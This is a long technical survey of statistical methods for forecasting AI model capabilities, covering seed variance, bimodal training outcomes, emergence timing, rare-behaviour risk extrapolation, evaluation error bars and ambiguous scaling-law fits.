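Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, post-trained another 35-billion-parameter model, which operates a computer by looking at the screen. The hardest correction they studied in depth was teaching the model to click a particular filter on a job site. Five training runs produced the right click on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. In an earlier draft, they had reported no successes in 14 trials and concluded that training could not fix this failure.

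To find the cause, they trained the model on each of three independently collected batches of data, using the same eight seeds for each batch. On the filter task, the batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Retesting the same checkpoint added almost none. About a third of the variance came from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained. One configuration, retrained without any change, scored 5% and then 86%. The batches differed mainly in how many useful corrections they contained. If a developer could count those corrections before training, they could use the count in the forecast to account for some of the variation that looks like luck.

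The two models probably differ so much because of where they started. The MLToolBench runs all started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same 80 training tasks, whereas Sahu and Pandey's model almost never made the right click before training. A model that is about to acquire a dangerous capability may be more like Sahu and Pandey's.

Error bars from a single run show little about how much the result would change if the model were trained again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the fine-tuning seed and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually report. *Why2Speak* (2026) estimated one behavioural effect in three runs with the same reward and got +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each estimate was statistically significant by its own run's controls, but the second had the opposite sign from the other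 two.

The randomness in sampled answers is the easiest to reduce. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks, its score from one attempt at each has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. With ten attempts at each task, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points. Always taking the model's most likely next word removes nearly all of this randomness, but then the test covers only one of the many answers a user could get. More attempts don't reduce the variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety results varied both between answers from one model and between fine-tuning seeds.

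### When the runs fall into two groups

A standard deviation describes the spread well if most runs land near the average. In Sahu and Pandey's ten runs of the filter task, however, about 40% clustered around a success rate of 9% and the other 60% around 80%, so the average described neither group. Five runs had been too few to reveal the second cluster, and even with ten the evidence for it was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

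The most thorough evidence comes from much smaller models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the successful runs' average score both rose gradually.

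Training only one model at each size can make this gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. With one run per size, however, a developer has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model do worse than a smaller one. A developer who sees the jump might wrongly conclude that the ability appears suddenly at a particular size.

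Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on a counting task rose in an almost straight line with model size under one random seed and jumped suddenly under another, even though the data and settings were the same. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule alone had not created the split.

Training large language models hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer with random ones, and continued training. They did this with 80 random seeds for each mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they never produced a valid choice,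 while the rest scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. Every copy of the larger model scored at about the guessing level or higher. The distribution of training loss over the same 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have known there were two groups.

These results do not yet show that frontier capabilities behave this way. Rebuilding a model's last layers differs from training it from scratch, and the answer format was most of what separated the two groups of MMLU runs. Across the ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues, the standard deviation was about two points or less on every benchmark, which is far too small for groups as far apart as those in the addition task. Two clusters seem most likely near the scale at which a model first learns a capability, which is also the scale a developer most needs to forecast if the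 capability is dangerous.

Larger models do not always vary less, either. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models learned to turn English statements into questions. Models with three layers all scored around 70% on the hardest sentences. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

### Predicting when an ability will appear during a run

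Some runs that fail to learn a skill might have learned it with more training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten runs at each of the five model sizes used in PolyPythias. Runs of the same size learned to continue a repeated string at very different points in training, and some runs of the smaller models never learned to do it. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

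In each run, the ability appeared abruptly when the model acquired certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. Copying those patterns into the checkpoint from just before then gave that checkpoint most of the ability. An internal change like this might give advance notice of an ability if part of the change happens early enough.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* turned this idea into a timed prediction for induction heads. When a word comes up again, these circuits find its earlier occurrence and predict whatever followed it. To do this they rely on a previous-token head, which links each word to the one before it and forms first. The forecast works as follows:

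1. Measure throughout training how strongly the model attends to the previous word.
2. Raise an alarm when that score crosses 0.10.
3. Predict that the ability will appear 975 steps later, give or take 150.

The paper trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first 15 runs were used to set the width of an interval meant to cover 90% of runs, and it covered all of the other 15. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice. The paper then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs, where it covered 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a new language.

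The fixed delay failed when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch of data used at each step made it 2.35 times longer. But the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the event. Across 80 runs this gives

t_event ≈ 1.19 × t_anchor

where t_anchor is the step at which the alarm sounds and t_event is the step at which the ability appears. The paper's interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times t_anchor, so an alarm at step 10,000 means that the ability should appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600.

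The author found this law in finished runs, then tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. All five results fell inside the interval. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an interval that was right only 55% of the time would contain all five results about once in twenty tries.

The paper measured false alarms on 33 runs in which the ability could not form, either because the data contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. In the original language, the alarm did not go off in any of the ten runs without repetition. In a second language, designed so that attending to the previous word was useful for other reasons, it went off in all ten runs where the ability could not form. Requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour as well as the internal signal eliminated the false alarms in both languages.

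The paper lists "frontier applicability" as not established. Researchers know the precursor of induction heads, but not of most capabilities that worry developers. A developer with one run also has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms, and any change in its training methods could alter the timing. Even without these problems, the forecast would cover only a run already under way, and only about the last sixth of the time before the ability appears.

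### Rare behaviours and the number of queries

Because a model's answers vary randomly, a test can miss rare harmful answers that may appear once many people use the model. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, one will almost never appear in a test of a thousand queries, but there is a 63% chance of at least one when users send a million.

In practice, the probability that a model produces a given behaviour varies greatly from query to query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability, and uses a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries.

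Let p be a query's elicitation probability, and let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, b − aψ. A result in the statistics of extremes makes this a reasonable assumption for many distributions. Setting the share equal to 1/n and solving for Q(n) gives a power law:

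−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−1/a), with c = e^(−b/a)

The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose it gives a Q of 10^(−8) for 100 queries and 10^(−6) for 1,000. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. Each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again, so Q is 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Over a wider range of test sizes and deployment sizes, the figure was 72%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the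 time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries.

These forecasts were for a larger set of queries from the same source as the test set, whereas real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. With only ten scores, chance can affect the fit. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, far too few to reach the billions of queries a popular model receives.

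Most importantly, this method extrapolates to more queries of the same model, not to a larger model. A larger model would have its own values of a and b, and the fit to the smaller model gives no information about them. Predicting them would require measuring how a and b change from one model to the next, which is a scaling forecast with all the usual difficulties.

### What helps, and what remains with one large run

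Repeating small training runs is the only direct way to measure how much pretraining results vary by chance. Enough runs can also show whether the results form two clusters. If 30% of runs fail, five runs will miss the failures completely 17% of the time, and ten runs will miss them 3% of the time. Comparing two training methods takes more runs, and Sahu and Pandey calculate that each method would need about 46 to detect an 18-point difference when the standard deviation is 30 points. A developer then has to assume that the spread at small sizes is informative about the spread at large ones, and the outliers in PolyPythias and the six-layer grammar models are reasons to be careful about that assumption.

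Averaging checkpoints takes almost no extra compute. Heineman and colleagues averaged the final checkpoints of each small model before predicting a model with 13 billion parameters, scoring the models by their loss on the correct answers. The prediction improved on 20 of 30 tasks. Prediction error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval. Giving each model, old or new, repeated attempts at each task reduces the noise from sampled answers.

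Monitoring a model during training can replace part of the forecast with observation, though perhaps not early on. In PolyPythias, a statistical summary of the weights could identify the two bad runs, but reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Even so, the result of a single large run depends partly on the random initial weights and data order. If the results of small runs fall into two groups, the forecast should give a probability for each outcome rather than an average that no run is likely to produce. The developer can test the large model after training, but a low score applies only to that model. Repeating the same training with a different seed could produce a result in the other group.

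## How much can a few models and a few hundred tasks tell us?

Even if retraining a model always gave the same result, a developer would still have to estimate the trend from a few models and a limited set of tasks. Errors in the models' scores cause errors in the trend's estimated slope, which throw the prediction off more the further the developer extrapolates.

### The error in a single score

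Most published test scores came without error bars when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate them. As in the earlier example, Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of p. For the largest model in that example, which scored 15% on 200 tasks, the interval is about 10% to 20%.

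The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few tasks or the pass rate is near zero. A model that solves none of 200 tasks gets a standard error of zero, which would mean that it could not solve any tasks in a larger test either. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0% to 1.9%. For a model that solves four of the 200, the usual interval is 0.1% to 3.9% and Wilson's is 0.8% to 5.0%.

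In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the usual intervals fail by simulating tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true pass rates they had chosen. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over pass rates from 0% to 100%, and coverage is much worse at low rates. If the true rate is 1%, a model fails all 100 tasks 37% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which stayed close to their stated coverage even on small tests. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

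Low scores are also less informative about a trend than their small standard errors suggest. Trends in pass rates are usually closer to straight lines in log odds than in percentages, and on the log-odds scale the 2% result is less precise than the 15% result. The odds at the top of its Wilson interval are nearly seven times the odds at the bottom, compared with about twice for the 15% result.

### When tasks come in groups

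The formula also assumes that each task is a separate piece of evidence. Many tests break this assumption, because writing ten questions about one passage takes less work than finding ten passages. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. A model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Survey statisticians summarise this loss in a number called the design effect:

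design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same group. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. Suppose a developer has 200 hacking tasks, ten on each of 20 simulated networks, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 200 tasks are as informative as about 54 independent ones, and the standard error of a 15% score is 4.9 percentage points instead of 2.5.

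*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this kind of calculation on real results. One test used school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so new variants of the same template added little information. On software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within repositories was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

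A developer with very few groups cannot estimate ρ from its own test. Qiu tried the standard remedy of resampling whole repositories to see how much the score changes. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Using earlier systems' results on the same tasks worked much better. With ten earlier systems and tasks from at least two repositories, Qiu could predict how much the spread would grow for a typical new system to within about 3%. A developer that keeps task-by-task results from its old models already has the data for this.

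### Why the error grows with distance

Let x be the number of tenfold steps in compute and y the log odds of passing a task. A forecaster has n models at x₁ to xₙ and fits a straight line. Each measured y differs from the true line by an independent error with variance σ². The fitted line always passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ), so the forecast for a new model at x* is

ŷ = ȳ + b(x* − x̄)

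The least-squares slope is b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² measures how spread out the models are.

There are two sources of error. The average ȳ has variance σ²/n. The slope is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx, and its variance works out at σ²/Sxx. The forecast multiplies the slope by the distance x* − x̄, which multiplies the variance by the square of that distance. The two errors are uncorrelated because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, so their variances add:

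Var(ŷ) = σ²(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

For the ladder of four models from 10^22 to 10^25 operations, x̄ is 1.5 and Sxx is 5. The variance of a forecast is therefore 1.5σ² at 10^26 operations, 2.7σ² at 10^27 and 4.3σ² at 10^28. These variances are for the trend itself, and an individual new model would also vary around the trend.

Errors at the ends of a ladder affect the forecast most because the forecast can be written as a weighted sum of the measurements, as in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and the models at the ends have the largest weights in absolute value. For the forecast at 10^27, the weights on the four models, from smallest to largest, are −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. If the largest model's score is 0.3 logits too high, the forecast is 0.39 logits too high. The same error in the second-smallest model's score lowers the forecast by only 0.03 logits. The squares of the weights add up to 2.7,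 as the formula requires.

We can also use the formula to compare ways of improving a ladder. For each option, this table shows the variance of the forecast at 10^27 operations and the extra compute needed, as a multiple of the compute used in the largest existing run.

| Ladder | Variance (× σ²) | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, 10^22 to 10^25 | 2.70 | – |
| Add three models between the existing ones | 1.89 | 0.35 |
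| Train all four sizes twice | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Add one smaller model at 10^21 | 1.80 | 0.0001 |
| Add one larger model at 10^26 | 1.10 | 10 |

Adding a single larger model reduces the variance more than repeating the whole ladder, because it both lengthens the ladder and moves its centre towards the target, but it also takes nine times as much compute. Adding a smaller model takes very little compute, but the table overstates how much it helps because it assumes that every score is equally precise. For the smaller model, at 10^21 operations, the logistic curve from the earlier example predicts a pass rate of about 1%, or two tasks out of 200. If the only error comes from the limited number of tasks, and the fit gives precise scores more weight, the smaller model cuts the variance by 21% rather than a third. The larger one cuts it by 76%, because its higher score can be measured more precisely.

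If the forecaster could be sure the trend was straight, the best use of four runs would be two at each end of the range, which would reduce the variance to 1.61σ². But the forecaster then can't detect a bend, because a straight line fits two sizes equally well whether or not the trend bends between them.

Testing every model on the same tasks also helps. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, all the scores will be too high, but much of this shared error cancels out of the slope. In Miller's example, two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and giving both models the same questions reduces the variance of the estimated difference between their scores by a third.

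Loss curves have an extra parameter, the floor E, which makes long extrapolations worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the usual loss formula several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart farther from it. At large enough scales, a loss forecast is little more than an estimate of the floor, and small models' losses are too far above the floor to estimate it precisely.

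The uncertainty was large enough to reverse a comparison between two designs that differed in where they placed a normalisation layer. The first design was better at sizes near those tested, whether or not the two shared a floor. At larger sizes, it stayed ahead if they shared a floor, but the second eventually overtook it if each had its own.

Poor tuning always raises a model's loss, and small models are harder to tune. In these experiments, 16 or fewer combinations of training settings at each size were too few to estimate the scaling law, while 256 gave an accurate estimate. When the small models are poorly tuned, loss appears to fall faster with size than it really does, so the forecast for a large model will tend to be too optimistic. The variance formula does not include this error.

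### An interval that was fifty times too narrow

The best-known scaling law shows that an interval can be wrong even when it is based on hundreds of runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to work out how to divide compute between model size and training data, in a study usually called Chinchilla after the model it led to. One of the study's three methods produced the loss formula given in the first section and the estimate that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to a power a between 0.454 and 0.455.

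Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula to the remaining 240 runs. To measure the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, which meant drawing 240 runs at random from those 240, with repeats allowed, and refitting the formula. They did this 4,000 times to see how much the result varied.

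Their estimate of a was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. That gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly fifty times the published width of 0.001. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have needed about 600,000 runs.

One of the original study's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The software adjusts the parameters until further changes make almost no difference to the error. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the differences small enough to stop the software prematurely. The same thing happened in every bootstrap refit. The parameters barely moved from their starting values, so all the refits agreed, which made the estimates look more precise than they were.

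*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again with a more exact method and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the first fit's solution, a common shortcut.

The early stop distorted the forecast as well as the interval. For the first section's model with 10 billion parameters, the published and corrected formulas both give a loss of about 2.13. With a hundred times as many parameters and tokens, the published formula gives 1.80 and the corrected one 1.88. On the S-curve from the first section's hacking example, a model with a loss of 1.80 solves 83% of the tasks, while one with a loss of 1.88 solves 51%.

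The study's main advice held up after the correction. The published formula had implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The corrected one implies about 20, which is what the study's other two methods recommended and what the team had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also varied the original analysis and found that the advice still held. The error would have been harder to notice in a project that used only one method.

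### Models from the same family

A forecaster with few models of their own can add published ones, but these often come in families. The Llama 3 models, for example, share training data, architecture and methods. If that data suits a test, every model in the family will score above the general trend, so ten related models provide less evidence about the trend than ten independent ones.

The design effect gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when models come from the same family. If 40 models come from eight families of five, and deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.6 between models in the same family, the design effect is 3.4. The 40 models then give about as precise an estimate of average performance as 12 independent models would.

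How much the differences between model families affect the fitted slope depends on which sizes each family covers. If every family includes both small and large models, the differences mostly cancel. If one family supplies the small models and another the large ones, the slope mixes the effect of scale with the difference between two developers' methods. A developer's own ladder of model sizes avoids this problem as long as the next model belongs to the same family. Once the developer changes its data or training methods, the next model is in effect the first member of a new family.

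Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, put the family effect into the forecast explicitly. They pooled 285 models from 170 families, with results on 12 public benchmarks. Their method assumes that a few underlying, or latent, abilities determine all the scores. For model i in family f,

abilityᵢ = αf + b₁·log(sizeᵢ) + b₂·log(dataᵢ) + b₃·log(sizeᵢ)·log(dataᵢ)

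All models in a family share the family effect αf, and the b coefficients are the same for every family. An S-shaped curve converts the abilities into an expected score on each benchmark, with a minimum equal to the score a model would get by guessing.

Four abilities were enough to describe the 12 benchmarks: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. They grew at different rates with data and model size. Mathematics had a coefficient of 0.77 on data and 0.43 on model size, while common sense had 0.38 on data and 0.84 on model size. A forecast based on compute alone would not account for this difference, because the same compute can go into more data or a larger model.

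To forecast a new model's score, the method runs a simulation:

1. Draw a plausible set of general parameters from the fit.
2. Draw a plausible family effect, given the scores of the family's existing models.
3. Draw a score for the new model, including random scatter.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

The result is a prediction interval because it covers an individual model's score as well as the average trend. Cai and colleagues withheld models such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2-72B, kept their smaller relatives in the data, and found that nearly all the intervals contained the measured scores. The intervals were fairly narrow except on two reasoning benchmarks, where scores did not rise cleanly with model size.

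This was an easier problem than forecasting a frontier model. The data covered models of up to 180 billion parameters, so the withheld models were larger than the other models in their families but not larger than every model in the fit. A developer building the largest model yet has no data from other families at that size. Most of the intervals' width came from the random scatter in step 3 rather than from errors in the estimated parameters, so adding more models of the same kind would not narrow them much. Part of that scatter probably comes from variables the method leaves out, such as the quality of the training data.

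### Getting more information from each task

We learn the most about a model's ability from tasks it has an even chance of passing. On the log-odds scale, the information from one task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing it. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 2%. Two hundred tasks that the model passes 2% of the time therefore measure its ability about as precisely as 16 tasks that it passes half the time.

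A developer could therefore add easier tasks to measure its smaller models, and use item response theory to put the easy and hard tasks on the same scale. This works only if both sets of tasks depend on the same ability. Progress on beginners' puzzles may not bring steady progress toward breaking into a defended network, and the precursor argument has the same weakness.

A developer can also make scores less noisy without adding tasks, by accounting for the difficulty of the tasks they have. On the software-repair tasks, Qiu reweighted each 40-task sample so that easy and hard tasks counted in the same proportions as in the full set. This reduced the standard deviation of the score from about 7 points to 5.5.

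Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from the model's randomness on each task. Repeated attempts at each task shrink only the second part. In the earlier example, a model has a 2% pass rate on 200 tasks, with a standard error of one percentage point. If the model has a 2% chance of solving every task, 100 attempts at each will cut the standard error to 0.1 points. If it always solves four of the tasks and never solves the rest, the extra attempts don't reduce it. Real tests lie between these two cases, and a few attempts per task will show roughly where. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests sampling until the interval is as narrow as the evaluator needs.

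For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can often read the model's probability for the correct answer directly instead of sampling. Miller gives another reason not to remove sampling noise by always taking the model's most likely answer. In one of his examples, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions, because it turns every probability into 0 or 1.

Repeated attempts are especially useful for small models that would otherwise score zero. The log odds of a zero score are minus infinity, so a forecaster who fits a straight line to log odds has to leave out the zeros. Doing so keeps the small models that got lucky and drops the ones that didn't, which makes the line too flat and the forecast too low. A forecaster can avoid this bias by fitting the curve to the numbers of passes and failures, but a measured pass rate of 0.3% gives far more information about the slope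 than a zero.

### Choosing which model to train next

A developer can also choose training runs by how much each would improve the forecast relative to its cost. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. The method starts with the cheapest runs and fits the scaling law to them. For each remaining run, it estimates how much the result would reduce the variance of the forecast at the target size, then divides this by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4. It picks the run with the highest value, refits the law with the result and repeats. If several very different sets of parameters fit well, the method also gives priority to runs that would distinguish between them.

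They tested this on 65 scaling laws in eight groups, using runs that other researchers had already completed. In every group, the method on average forecast the largest runs at least as well as fitting all the data did, using about 10% of the total training cost (50% in two of the groups). For laws about training with limited data, the chosen runs gave an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect forecast, compared with 0.12 for runs picked at random on the same budget. Simply choosing large runs also worked less well. Across the eight groups, the average R² was 0.79 for the method's chosen runs, 0.61 for the more expensive half of all the runs and 0.32 for the cheaper half. The group on the choice of training settings stayed hard to forecast, with an R² of only 0.22.

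*Small-Scale Experiments* derives a similar rule for dividing a tuning budget between model sizes. Its example has four sizes, each run uses four times as much compute as one at the size below, and the target is one step beyond the largest. Under the rule, the largest size should get about 20% fewer runs than the next one down, but about three times as much compute. Nobody has tested this rule in practice. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) also counts the compute used for tuning when choosing runs, since an untuned run is a poor guide to the best loss at its size.

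### Every interval assumes a curve

All these methods assume that the trend has a particular form. In the earlier example with three curves, testing on ten times as many tasks narrowed the logistic curve's interval to 36–49%. That interval excludes the other two curves' forecasts of 59% and 25%, although even with the extra tasks, neither fit the data clearly worse than the logistic curve did.

The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest the same problem. Their selected runs often gave better forecasts than all the runs did, whereas extra data would normally have helped if the formulas had been exactly right. Probably, as they also suggest, the formulas were slightly wrong and fitting the many small runs closely pulled the curves away from the large ones. They warn that the method may be unreliable when an abrupt change lies beyond the existing runs and the assumed formula doesn't allow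 for one.

A forecaster can relax the assumption by allowing more curve shapes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that most scaling-law forecasts give a single number with no interval. They trained a neural network on artificial curves with up to four segments, some of which rise before falling again, so it could produce a range of forecasts without being told which shape to use. The range still rests on an assumption, because if the observed data end while one of these artificial curves is falling, the curve never breaks again. Lee and colleagues chose this because almost anything could follow an unexpected break, and the intervals would become too wide to use. A sudden jump in a dangerous capability just beyond the largest existing model would be such a break.

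## Why do curves that fit the same results disagree about larger models?

A forecaster who fits curves to a scaling ladder usually keeps only the one with the smallest error. Often many of the others fit almost as well, and some give very different forecasts for a larger model. These curves may use the same formula with different parameters, or a different formula.

### One formula, many good fits

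The standard formula for loss has five parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A₁·N^(−α₁) + A₂·D^(−α₂)

The forecaster knows the size N, the training data D and the measured loss L of each model in the ladder, and has to find the floor E, the two sizes A₁ and A₂, and the two exponents. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined the procedure that most researchers use, which comes from the Chinchilla study:

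1. Choose a grid of starting values for the parameters. The original grid had 4,500 combinations.
2. From each starting point, adjust the parameters step by step to reduce the fitting error, until no small change reduces it further.
3. Keep the result with the smallest fitting error.

The fitting error is the average penalty for the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Once a prediction is off by more than about 0.1%, the penalty grows in proportion to the difference rather than to its square, so a few outliers can't dominate the fit.

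The procedure needs many starting points because the fitting error is non-convex. Plotted over all possible parameter values, the error forms a landscape with several valleys, and a search that only moves downhill stops at the bottom of the valley it started in. The forecaster gets the lowest point that any search reached, but doesn't know whether a lower one exists.

Even a perfect search doesn't remove flat directions, along which very different parameter values give nearly the same fitting error. Mlodozeniec and Frei use the term near-minimisers for parameter settings whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but almost equally good fits the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

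### How the floor and the exponent trade off

The simpler formula L = E + A·C^(−α) shows where a flat direction comes from. The first section's ladder had losses of 2.35, 2.16, 2.03 and 1.93 at 10^21 to 10^24 operations. Those losses came from a curve with a floor, E, of 1.70, but curves with floors of 1.60 and 1.75 also pass within 0.008 of all four. In the experiments described earlier, a small model's loss varied by about that much between training runs.

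| Floor E | Exponent α | Loss at 10^24 | Loss at 10^27 | Tasks solved at 10^27 (of 100) | Compute to reach a loss of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.119 | 1.93 | 1.74 | 94 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 1.70 | 0.150 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 88 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1.75 | 0.174 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 82 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

The slope of the curve explains why the two parameters can compensate for each other. Differentiating the formula gives

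dL/d(ln C) = −α(L − E)

The ladder shows fairly precisely how fast the loss is falling, which determines the product of α and the gap above the floor. In the middle of this ladder the loss is about 2.09, and the product is about 0.058 for all three curves (0.119 × 0.49, 0.150 × 0.39 and 0.174 × 0.34). A higher floor makes the gap smaller, so α has to be larger to give the same product. The curves then differ only in curvature, because one with a higher floor levels off sooner, and over this range that difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

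The compute needed to reach a loss of 1.80 differs 27-fold between the curves with the highest and lowest floors. Such ratios can exaggerate a disagreement. For a loss of 1.75 the ratio would be infinite, because the curve with a floor of 1.75 never reaches it, yet at 10^27 operations the forecasts differ by only 0.06 in loss and 12 tasks out of 100. Whether that difference matters depends on where the capability threshold is.

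Real ladders show the same sensitivity. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models from the Pythia series with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. Those data were enough to show that a floor was needed. Losses far above the floor may not be enough, because a straight line on logarithmic axes is a good approximation there, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains.

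Comparisons between two designs are sometimes more reliable than forecasts for either one. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compared two designs for models that handle both images and text. It refitted their scaling laws after moving the shared floor for multimodal loss up or down by as much as 10%. The difference between the designs' exponents stayed between 0.077 and 0.078. The individual exponents shifted more, as did the scale at which one design was forecast to overtake the other.

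### How large the disagreement can get

Mlodozeniec and Frei first showed the effect on ten artificial losses with 2% noise, at compute ranging from 10^17 to 10^21 operations. They fitted the three-parameter formula and found two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the smallest possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. They had designed the data so that several curves would fit almost equally well, so we can't infer from this example how often such large differences occur.

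They then fitted the five-parameter formula to four published ladders, each with 81 to 149 runs, including those for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. Each fit used 3,125 starting points, close to the usual number. They then searched for parameters that fitted at least as well but gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Between these two extremes, the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. The true ranges may be wider, because the search could have missed more extreme fits.

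Part of that disagreement comes from poor optimisation rather than from the data. The fitting errors from the 3,125 starting points were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. If the returned fit is far from the best one, many mediocre curves count as "at least as good", and a better search would rule them out. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. On the Llama 3 ladder, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125, because the smaller grid was not a subset of the larger one and happened to include a better starting point.

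### Finding the whole range

To separate the two causes, a forecaster needs to know the true minimum of the fitting error and the forecasts of all the curves whose error is close to that minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei find both with branch and bound, a standard optimisation method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once.

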